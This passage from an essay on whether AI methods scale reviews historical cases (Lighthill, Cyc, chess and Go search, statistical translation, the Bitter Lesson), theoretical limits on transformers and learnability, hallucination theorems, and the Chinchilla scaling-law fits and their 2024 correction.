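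In Schank's experience, a program that handles fifty examples in a real subject is more than ten times as big as one that handles five, because the exceptions multiply. Outsiders assume it is about the same size, or perhaps twice as big. A scaling claim depends on each new example taking less work than the last, so that continued effort eventually succeeds. If each takes more, a good demonstration may be the best the method ever does.

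Few researchers found out whether their methods would scale. Until the early 1980s, Schank says, nearly every AI program was a doctoral thesis that proved its idea on a few examples, and nobody had the job of finishing it. Drew McDermott criticized a related habit in his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. As Paine (2009) summarizes it in a blog post with the same title, a researcher writes version I of a program, works out what is wrong with it, and then behaves as though version II existed. This discourages anyone else from building version II, since the problem looks solved, so nobody tests whether the idea scales.

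By 1984, companies were selling AI programs built from experts' rules, and investors were enthusiastic. At a conference panel that year, published as *The Dark Ages of AI*, McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) discussed the "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. Schank, who was also on the panel, had been warning that ridiculous expectations would cause an "AI winter".

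### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Britain's AI winter came early. The Science Research Council, which funded most British university science, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician outside the field, to assess AI. After two months' work, he found disappointment throughout the field and singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion (*Lighthill Report*, 1973). As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items in it grows far faster.

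His clearest case was theorem proving. Logicians had shown that a mechanical procedure can find a proof of any valid statement in a standard system of logic, and in the 1950s researchers hoped to run such procedures on computers. But a program that starts with ten statements and derives one new statement from every pair it has would have 55 statements after one round, 1,495 after two, about 1.1 million after three, and more than 600 billion after four. Faster computers barely help, and more knowledge makes the problem worse. A program that starts with twenty statements would have about 241 million after three rounds, over 200 times as many as one that starts with ten.

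Lighthill wrote that programs did work when people put in a great deal of human knowledge about one subject. DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings, succeeded because its makers had studied how the two were related in great detail. Lighthill counted this against AI, because the intelligence came from people.

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy said he thought James Lighthill had missed the point about the combinatorial explosion. Researchers had known about it from the beginning, McCarthy wrote, and a "heuristic" was by definition a device for reducing it. He thought the hard research problem was how to represent knowledge in a program at all. But he conceded that every so often someone invented a general scheme that was supposed to solve any problem once it had the relevant facts, and that this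 had twice led to published predictions that failed. He thought one such scheme would most likely prove adequate eventually, and asked inventors to be more guarded in the meantime.

Lighthill's diagnosis of theorem proving was right for the methods he saw. His forecasts were much worse. He called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach", but in the 1990s banks began using neural networks to read handwritten checks. He also thought a machine could learn to recognize spoken words only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. In 1974, a Yale colleague of Schank's had a program that recognized the digits by comparing each sound with ten stored patterns. Schank concluded that this method could not extend to hundreds of thousands of words and therefore was not AI. By 1991 he admitted that one could now imagine a program that stored every word in English. Ordinary speech was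 eventually recognized by statistical models and then neural networks, trained on large collections of recordings.

The report had consequences long before anyone could check its forecasts. British academics and their funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

### Cyc and the knowledge threshold

The largest test of hand-written knowledge began in 1984, when Douglas Lenat set out to write down common sense. Two of his earlier programs, both designed to search for discoveries, led him to the project. The first, AM, started in the mid-1970s with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It arrived at prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, then stopped finding anything interesting. The second, EURISKO, could also revise its own rules. Lenat used it to design a fleet that won a war-game tournament in 1981, though he gave himself 60 percent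 of the credit. EURISKO eventually stopped producing interesting results too. Lenat concluded that such programs stall because they contain so little knowledge.

Lenat's 1987 paper *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* turned this into a theory. He proposed that a program needs to know a great deal about the world to do anything complex well. To cope with surprises, it must also be able to fall back on more general knowledge or draw analogies with distant subjects. Each hypothesis came with a threshold beyond which the program's behavior would change qualitatively.

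Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, expanded the argument in 1991. They argued that learning takes place at the edge of what one already knows, so a system that knows almost nothing learns almost nothing. Reading in particular depends on common sense that writers leave out. People therefore have to enter every fact by hand until the system knows enough to read for itself, and from then on each thing it reads makes the next easier. Lenat compared this to priming a pump.

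Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, replied in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991) that Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone from broad intuitions to an engineering plan without addressing the conceptual questions in between, such as what makes the symbols in a computer refer to anything in the world. If Smith was right, entering more facts would not help, because the problem was the nature of the entries themselves.

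Cyc stored its knowledge as statements of logic and combined them to reach conclusions. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World with Logic*, recalls that Lenat at first seemed to regard the search for correct inferences as the main problem. Search remained a serious problem because a general reasoning program was far too slow with that much knowledge. The team therefore wrote faster programs for particular kinds of question, and eventually had more than 1,100. In 2010 they turned off the most general program because the system ran faster without it. The team had avoided the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described by writing special cases, each of which took more human work.

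In the late 1980s, Lenat's group expected Cyc to start learning mostly on its own around the end of 1994. In 1991 the estimated break-even point was about ten million facts. In 1995 the group expected learning to begin within ten years, and by 2001 Lenat spoke of reaching 100 million facts by 2007. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes final figures of about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years from an archival history by Yuxi Liu. Cyc therefore had about three times as many assertions as the 1991 threshold, but in 2023 Lenat and Gary Marcus wrote that people still checked each new axiom by hand before it was added.

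Cyc did become a useful product, though it was still a long way from a machine that reads the world's books. By 2016 a company called Lucid was selling it, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). One application let doctors at the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies by typing requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window." The program was meant to show its chain of reasoning for each patient it picked.

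It is harder to establish why Cyc failed than that it did. Logic may be the wrong form for common sense, or 30 million statements may be too few. Ernest Davis and Marcus, both sympathetic to symbolic methods, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. Without one, outsiders can say that the threshold was not where Lenat put it, but a defender can always claim that it is higher.

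The economist Robin Hanson defended Cyc in 2008, in a dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thought Lenat was wasting his life. Hanson thought it plausible that researchers overrated clever designs, and that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He said that any large project would attract complaints about its particular choices, and that no other source of knowledge came close to Cyc in size and integration. He also expected AI systems that could use Cyc to arrive well before systems that could use ordinary human writing. A commenter wondered whether an AI might skip curated databases and use Wikipedia and the open web directly.

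The commenter's guess describes language models fairly well. These models learned from ordinary text without Cyc's help, so Hanson had the order wrong. So did Lenat, who dismissed training neural networks from scratch as hoping for a "free lunch". But Lenat's first principle has held up better than his project. Systems became much more capable once they had an enormous amount of general knowledge, and that knowledge helped them read. Lenat was wrong about where the knowledge would come from and what form it would take.

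### Chess and Go

Search in computer chess is the best example of a method that scaled. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 39 years after the prediction, by examining about 200 million positions a second with a kind of search known since the 1950s.

The search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the final positions, and works back to find the best first move. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight half-moves ahead means considering more than two trillion sequences. Alpha-beta pruning removes most of them. If a program has already found a move that keeps the game level, and sees that a second move lets the opponent win a piece for nothing, it can drop the second move without examining the opponent's other replies.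 If it examines moves in the ideal order, it needs to check only about three million sequences. Unlike learned heuristics, alpha-beta pruning carries no risk of discarding a move that could affect the result.

Hubert Dreyfus had attacked this approach in 1965. He argued that strong players "zero in" on the part of the board that matters instead of counting out alternatives, and that programs that counted them out would run into exponential growth. He observed that no program could play even amateur chess. Two years later, Richard Greenblatt's program beat him. Dreyfus afterwards said that he had been describing the programs of the day, not making a prediction. His wording allows that reading, though many readers had taken it as a prediction. Seymour Papert complained that Dreyfus treated his own failure to see a solution as proof that there was none, and that complaint applies well here.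 Dreyfus may have been right about how people play chess, but that had no bearing on whether a machine could win another way.

Experts in the field made a milder version of the same mistake. McCarthy bet the Scottish master David Levy £250 that chess programs would get beyond the level of an experienced amateur by 1978, and lost. He thought master-level play would take more than better tree search, and that programs would have to represent "chess ideas" and break positions into smaller problems. He was wrong about that too, because most of the improvement came from better hardware and refinements to the old search.

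In chess, unlike story understanding, anyone at the time could measure how much extra computing power improved play, because programs played rated games. Around 1980, Ken Thompson had versions of his chess machine Belle play one another at different search depths, and each additional half-move added roughly 200 rating points. A forecaster with that figure and a guess about hardware could have made a reasonable estimate of when a machine would beat the world champion. The closest equivalent for FRUMP was that a year of hired labor had produced a slight improvement.

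The same method made little progress in Go, partly because a typical position has about 250 legal moves and partly because nobody could write a rule for judging who was winning that was comparable to counting pieces in chess, which gives a rough idea. In 2006 researchers began scoring positions by playing out many semi-random games from each one, which brought programs to the level of strong amateurs. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. It used neural networks to suggest moves and estimate who was ahead. These networks were trained first on human games and then on games AlphaGo played against itself. A version released the next year used no human games and was stronger.

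A 1997 prediction that search with more computing power would eventually master Go would have been right, but a prediction that chess search would scale to Go would have been wrong, because mastering Go also took two new ideas. Current scaling claims are hard to judge because it is unclear whether new ideas like these count as routine.

Schank raised another objection to chess. A method can scale within a subject or to the larger subjects that include it. Researchers had taken up chess hoping to learn how to solve problems in general. Deep Blue's search played superb chess but taught them very little about anything else. It is the field's great success at the first kind of scaling, but like SHRDLU it did not achieve the second, which a claim about AGI requires.

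### Translation without rules

Translation came back as a problem in statistics. From the late 1980s, a group at IBM trained programs on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, the program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e).

The first term is the probability of the English sentence, estimated from English text. The second is the probability that a translator would produce f from e, estimated from matched pairs of sentences. Nobody had to write a grammar or list the meanings of words. More text gave better estimates, and by 2007 Google was training its models of English on up to two trillion words.

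These systems were useful but often clumsy. They processed only a few words at a time, so they had the weakness Bar-Hillel had pointed out in Weaver's plan. In 2016 Google switched to neural networks that processed the whole sentence, and reported that translation errors fell by an average of about 60 percent across several major language pairs. Large language models, trained on far more than translations, came next.

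In his survey of the field, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), Bar-Hillel criticized the "overestimation" of statistics and of what its supporters called the empirical approach. He was probably right that statistics had little to offer then, given the computers and the amount of machine-readable text available. Weaver turned out to be half right. The words around "pen" do not contain the fact that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens, however many of them a program reads. But a network can learn the relative sizes of things from millions of other texts and apply them to this one. Such a network is a rough version of the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought absurd, built from text that people wrote for other purposes.

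### "The Bitter Lesson"

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from this history in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress later levels off, and the breakthrough comes from general methods that use ever cheaper computing power. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep making use of more computing power. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

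The essay's argument fits Cyc, FRUMP and rule-based translation well. It also explains why good researchers kept choosing methods that eventually lost out, since hand-written knowledge gave better results within the length of a research grant. Lighthill saw in 1972 that the programs that worked were the ones given a lot of human knowledge, and he took this for a permanent fact about computers.

Sutton's examples are all methods that succeeded, though. Logical theorem proving in the 1950s was also a general method that was supposed to benefit from faster machines, but the combinatorial explosion cancelled the gains. AM and EURISKO relied on search and a form of learning, and both eventually stopped making progress. The General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw in the late 1950s, was general but never got far beyond puzzles. A researcher in 1960 who wanted to back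 general methods would have had several to choose from, most of which achieved little. Sutton's lesson is to prefer methods that scale, but it offers little help in recognizing them beforehand.

The essay also plays down how much human knowledge the winning systems contained. Deep Blue scored positions using thousands of features that its engineers chose with help from grandmasters, and AlphaGo began by learning from records of human games. Statistical translation depended on the work of generations of human translators. People still supplied the knowledge, but as data rather than written rules. The examples give less reason for confidence in scaling where such data is scarce and no game result or proof checker can show whether an answer is correct.

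Progress also required new ideas. Computing power grew steadily from 1997 to 2016, but that alone did not extend the success of chess programs to Go. Researchers first had to find a different way to judge positions. Sutton does not deny this, since he was advising researchers on what kind of idea to look for. His advice has held up, but it supports the moderate scaling claim much more than the strong one.

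### Is there a base rate?

Of nine earlier methods, five stalled (rule-based translation, SHRDLU, FRUMP, logical theorem proving and Cyc) and four succeeded (chess search, Go search with neural networks, and speech recognition and translation learned from data). Even if these were a fair sample of independent cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 14 to 79 percent, a range that includes almost every estimate people hold.

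These cases are not a fair sample. Historians remember Cyc for its size and SHRDLU for its fame, while hundreds of theses whose programs worked on only a few examples are forgotten. Including them would sharply lower the success rate. But many of those programs came with no serious promise that they would scale, and McDermott's complaint suggests that many were never properly tested. The successes are also not independent. Most of the recent ones are neural networks trained on large amounts of data, so they are closer to one success that spread than to several separate ones.

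The score also depends on what counts as success. Chess search failed if it had to succeed within Simon and Newell's ten years, but succeeded if there was no deadline. Statistical translation scaled for two decades and then lost to neural networks, so it could count as either. Rule-based translation failed, though machine translation as a whole has been a great success. Cyc is hard to score because of Lenat's own view of long odds. The profile *Doug Lenat* opens with his remark that anyone offered "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works" should take it. A project with those odds will probably fail, so its failure counts little against the person who gave them, and more against the dates he gave in public.

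The skeptics' record also depends on what they were predicting. They were mostly right that particular methods would stall. Bar-Hillel was right about rules, Schank about SHRDLU, and Lighthill about unguided theorem proving. The main exception was Dreyfus, who was wrong about chess. But skeptics were mostly wrong when they went on to say that the problem itself was out of reach. Machines now translate, take dictation, read handwriting and help prove major theorems. This record supports the expectation that AI will reach a given level by some method more than it supports the claim that the current method will get it there.

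Current methods have the features that set chess apart from FRUMP. Developers can measure how much they gain from more computing power, as the scaling laws describe, and the knowledge comes from data that nobody has to enter by hand. Cyc had neither advantage. But Belle's rating measured chess skill, which was what its makers wanted, and nobody has an equivalent rating for general intelligence.

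## What theory can rule out

A proof could settle a scaling claim without anyone having to build the system. It could show that no network of a certain kind can do a task, however big it is, or that a feasible amount of training always produces a network that can. Nobody has proved either about AGI. The theorems people cite in the dispute are narrower, and each rests on assumptions that may not hold for the systems developers build.

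A proof that scaling is enough would have to show that weights that do the job exist, that training can find them at an affordable cost, and that the system has some source for the facts the job requires. Refuting any one of these would prove that scaling can't be enough.

### What a transformer can compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes every position in the text at once. A model with 100 layers does roughly 100 rounds of work before it produces a word, whether the text is ten words long or ten thousand. Some problems seem to need a chain of steps that gets longer with the input. One example is working out where five cups end up after someone shuffles them by swapping two at a time. Each swap acts on the result of the one before, so the chain grows with the number of swaps.

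*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0, which circuits of a fixed depth can handle. If some standard conjectures about computation are true, that class excludes keeping track of shuffled cups and working out whether a route along one-way streets leads from one place to another. Better training can't remove this limit, because it applies even with ideal weights. A deeper network can handle longer inputs, but any given network will fail on these problems when the inputs are long enough.

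The limit changes if the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, because it can use the text to keep track of its progress. How much the limit changes depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length, n.

| Written steps | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, and still not one-way routes |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking the cups |
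| About n² | Whether a one-way route exists |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The proof shows how each written step can record one step of a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer. To read a cell of the machine's memory, the transformer finds the latest entry about that cell in its own text. It can therefore simulate t steps of the machine by writing t steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's work in roughly t² + n² steps, so a transformer that writes a polynomial number of steps can solve only problems in P.

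Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealized form of attention (the mechanism for looking back at earlier text), a slightly altered network design, and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. Real models use fixed precision, but *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a result by Li and colleagues that writing out steps also lets fixed-precision transformers solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

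Running time is a bigger problem. If a model needs n² steps for an input of n words, it has to write ten billion steps for a street map that takes up 100,000 words, which takes more than three years at 100 steps a second. An ordinary route-finding program would finish almost at once, so there is little reason for a model that can call one to work out the route in writing.

These results refute one scaling claim, that with enough data, a transformer answering in a single pass will learn to track the cups through shuffles of any length. Developers got around this limit by changing how the model works on a problem; a bigger training run alone would not have been enough. The results also make it hard to argue that suitable weights can't exist. If human thinking is a computation that runs in polynomial time, some transformer of this idealized kind could carry it out, given enough written steps,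 though the results don't show that training would find its weights.

### Why a hard problem can have easy cases

Many arguments that training can't find the weights rely on NP-hardness. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

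Training a neural network is itself NP-hard in the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest about a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each either on or off. Given a list of examples labeled yes or no, it is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) to decide whether any weights would make the network classify all of them correctly. Yet developers routinely train networks with billions of weights. The theorem rules out a fast method that works on every possible list of examples, but it doesn't establish how hard the lists used in practice are. Developers also don't insist on a perfect fit from the smallest possible network. The theorem still implies that good weights can exist without any guarantee that training will find them.

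*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) gives a standard example of a hard problem with easy cases. The satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". It is NP-complete, but a computer can solve it quickly if every condition has only two parts. "A or B" means that if A is false, B has to be true, so a program can pick a value for A and follow the consequences until it finishes or runs into a contradiction. The hardness of satisfiability in general therefore doesn't show that a particular list of conditions is hard, and showing that requires examining the list itself.

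NP-hardness also limits people, if thinking is a form of computation. Nobody can find the best plan in every possible situation, so a system doesn't have to do so to match people. A hardness theorem could be an obstacle to AGI only if it showed that building the system was hard, not just that the system would face hard problems.

### Is human behavior too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved this. They accept that human cognition is a computation, and may even be a fast one. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves like a person.

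They set the standard for success very low. If B is the set of possible behaviors and B_s the set of behaviors a person might show in situation s, a program A succeeds if

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The first term on the right is the chance that a randomly chosen behavior is human-like. The second is a small margin that may shrink as situations become more complex, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 over some fixed power of their size, n. Suppose 4 behaviors out of 1,000 would be human-like in each situation, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n². Then a random choice would be human-like 0.4 percent of the time, and the program's choice has to be human-like only 0.41 percent of the time. Dr. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

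The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw as many pairs (x, y) as it likes from some source, where x is a string of bits and y is a single bit. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are very different.

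1. Suppose a fast learning method M can solve Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any instance of the puzzle and give its pairs to M, as if x were a situation and y a person's behavior.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh pairs, and repeat the whole process several times.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
5. This solves the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara showed to be impossible, so M can't exist.

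Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system produced in the near future will be a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They conclude the same about systems for single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also reject building a mind piece by piece, because a tractable way to make the pieces and fit them together would be a tractable solution to the original problem.

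Guerzhoy disputes step 2. The method M was supposed to learn from human behavior, but the pairs in the puzzle can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, and a method that works well on human behavior could fail on those pairs. The proof uses the letter D for both kinds of source, which makes the switch easy to miss. If D means any such source, the proof is valid but shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If D means human behavior, the proof fails because nobody has shown how to turn an arbitrary instance of the puzzle into a question about what people do.

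To show that the argument must contain an error, Guerzhoy replaces "human behavior" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also prove that no computer can learn to label those photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012. It would even prove that a computer can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

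Treating human behavior as almost arbitrary is unlikely to repair the proof, because that behavior has a great deal of structure. Chess players follow the rules, for example, and a learning method can have built-in tendencies that suit such structure, as image networks do for photographs. A more promising argument is that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so human behavior must contain patterns that nobody can learn from examples. Guerzhoy answers that if the data includes the intermediate steps, the patterns may become much easier to learn, and if it leaves them out, the problem may no longer be a natural one. Nobody expects a learner to predict messages encrypted with a secret key it has never seen. A successful repair would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behavior, which doesn't exist.

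This objection defeats the proof as a claim about AGI. The proof also sets a low standard for success: if the theorem applied to human behavior, no feasible training could beat chance even slightly once situations became complex. But language models predict people's next words far better than chance, even with thousands of words of context. Because the theorem is about how the required resources grow with complexity, success at any particular level doesn't contradict it. However, the theorem doesn't establish the level at which training becomes infeasible, and AGI has to handle only situations as complex as those people handle.

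Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behavior is learnable. Van Rooij and Guest still hold their view. According to Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, they wrote a new paper in 2026, and van Rooij, citing their earlier research, repeated that no amount of training will bring AI systems to human-level cognition.

Their objection to the word "inevitable" is stronger. They argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must prove that a tractable method exists and that developers have it. Nobody has such a proof. But a person who gives AGI a 60 percent chance needs only good evidence.

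*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues formally that generality is always relative to some distribution of tasks. Doing well on human prompts and benchmarks shows that a model is competent on those, but not on every possible distribution. Test scores therefore can't prove unlimited generality, though people don't have unlimited generality either. The argument gives a mathematical reason for requiring a scaling claim to specify the tasks it covers.

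### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so knowing thousands of them doesn't help you work out another. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used such facts to prove a lower limit on how often certain models state falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

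Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the remaining data doesn't include that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, about 20 percent of new statements drawn from the same source will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the training data. If the model gives a date for each of them, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

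For birthdays, the theorem states that with at least 99 percent probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training statements and s is the share that appear only once. In the example, the second and third terms come to about two percentage points, so the model makes errors at least 18 percent of the time, minus δ.

The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration, which is how far the probabilities it gives to statements differ from how often such statements occur in the data. Training on text makes δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by rescaling its probabilities. A calibrated model outputs "I don't know" about as often as the writers of its training data did, and people who write about a birthday usually know it. So the model gives a date even when it has no information about the birthday.

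The theorem assumes error-free training data and doesn't depend on the network's design, so it would still apply with cleaner text or more parameters. More text helps with people it mentions again, but it also introduces new people, so the share of facts that appear only once needn't fall. Kalai and colleagues distinguish these errors from those of a model poorly suited to its task. For example, a model that sees only the last two words can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", but a better model removes that error.

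But the theorem applies only to base models, which have been trained on text and given no further training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" for everything else, never produces a falsehood. The theorem does not apply to this program because it is badly calibrated as a model of text. Later training can push a language model in the same direction.

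Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors persist largely because of how developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining earns nothing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 60 percent sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points by answering, so it should abstain.

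Looking things up helps more, because a retrieved page can supply a fact that the weights lack, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing. For knowledge representation, the theorem rules out a model that answers every question from memory without error, which people can't do either. It still allows for a reliable system that looks something up when its weights lack the answer.

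*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) offers a broader theory, in which each task has its own ceiling and scaling closes the gap to it at a certain rate. It starts from the observation that the best models are nearly perfect at grade-school mathematics but do much worse at creative writing and long tasks with many steps. A proven ceiling on a specific task would be a serious objection to a scaling claim, but it might not hold if the setup changed. For example, a model can avoid the limit on birthdays if later training teaches it to say "I don't know" whenever it lacks the fact.

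### Is an ingredient missing?

Other arguments hold that general intelligence requires something that scaling can't supply. In 2023, skeptics argued that predicting text is a different task from doing science, and that thought needs discrete symbols that combine by rules, which networks don't naturally form. They also argued that networks resemble fixed circuits rather than programs, and tend to lose old skills when developers keep training them on new material. As evidence of memorization, they noted that GPT-3 could play chess but struggled with a maze of about five locations described in words.

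Each of these arguments might also imply that people aren't generally intelligent, since evolution selected brains for survival and reproduction rather than science, and brains have finite wiring and forget things. A skeptic can answer that brains may have something that networks lack. This is plausible, since a brain isn't a blank network trained on text, but the argument then depends on that difference, and the skeptic has to say what it is.

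The precise version of the argument about circuits correctly identified a limit on models that answer in a single pass, but Merrill and Sabharwal showed that written steps remove it. The skeptical argument that holds up better is about what training tends to find. A plain network can represent anything that a specialized image network can, if it is wide enough, but in practice it doesn't learn the same solution. So showing that a network *could* represent symbols and rules is weak evidence that it will learn them, and only experiments can show whether it does.

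*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes a more sweeping claim, that AGI is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the systems that developers would have to model to produce it. But language models write fluent English even though nobody has an adequate mathematical theory of English. One could reply that a trained network is itself a mathematical model of English, and an inadequate one, but that reply requires a measurable standard of adequacy, which would turn the claim of impossibility into a prediction about test results.

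The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum makes a milder case in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026). He argues that there is far more to intelligence than language, citing young children as evidence, and favors combining language with probabilistic programs and Bayesian models of cognition. Children show that language isn't the only route to intelligence, but that doesn't rule out a system trained mainly on language becoming intelligent.

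Bakshi (2026), a lawyer, gives the most elaborate recent version in *What General Intelligence Requires*, which lists 23 constraints on general intelligence drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is symbol grounding, which requires that a system's symbols connect to things in the world and not just to other symbols. Each constraint must be necessary for any general intelligence, independent of the others, specific to its own level of description, and supported by at least two separate fields. Bakshi argues that the constraints are "non-reducible", meaning that nobody can restate the concepts of law or economics in the terms of computer science, and concludes from this that neither a single advance in network design nor continued scaling can produce AGI on its own.

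The conclusion doesn't follow, because two properties can need separate explanations and still have the same cause. Natural selection, a single process, produced all the abilities on Bakshi's list that people have. Bakshi takes the idea of non-reducibility from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who based it on the observation that very different physical systems can have the same higher-level property. If anything, that leaves room for a neural network to have such a property too.

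It is also hard to show that a constraint is necessary for *any* general intelligence when human beings are the only example. Bakshi acknowledges this and says some of the constraints may be reducible, or solvable with designs already in development. Seventeen of the 23 have not yet been fully investigated. But Bakshi also makes five predictions, each tied to a family of benchmarks and a result that would refute it. Demski asked Tsvi for predictions of this sort, which give developers a way to prove the argument wrong.

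## Measured trends and how far they can be extended

Theory doesn't establish where current methods will stop improving, so forecasters mostly extend measured trends. The most exact of these is the fall in a language model's loss as developers increase its parameters and training text.

### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or computing power. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the best-known one:

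L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite network, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having finite text. A and B determine how large these extra losses are, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

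The team also built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81.

Loss is measured in nats per token. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 percent, and a loss of 1.81 raises that to about 16 percent. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations for N parameters and D tokens, so getting this improvement by increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times the computing power. Adding parameters alone would achieve less, because even an infinitely large network trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.85. This is why forecasters worry about the supply of text.

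Chinchilla is now a historical example. By 2024 Meta was training its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla formula is still the usual starting point for extrapolation, although its constants turned out to be wrong.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from DeepMind's plots and found that the published constants didn't fit it. The published confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required over 600,000 experiments and DeepMind probably ran fewer than 500. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication had added a substantial bias. The paper's new estimates were E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2085.4, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

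| Parameters and text | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| A hundred times both | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The losses predicted by the two fits differ by about 0.04 at Chinchilla's size and by 0.13 in the limit of infinite parameters and data. With the 2022 constants, a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and training data would have a slightly lower loss than the minimum possible under the 2024 constants, although that minimum is uncertain by a few hundredths.

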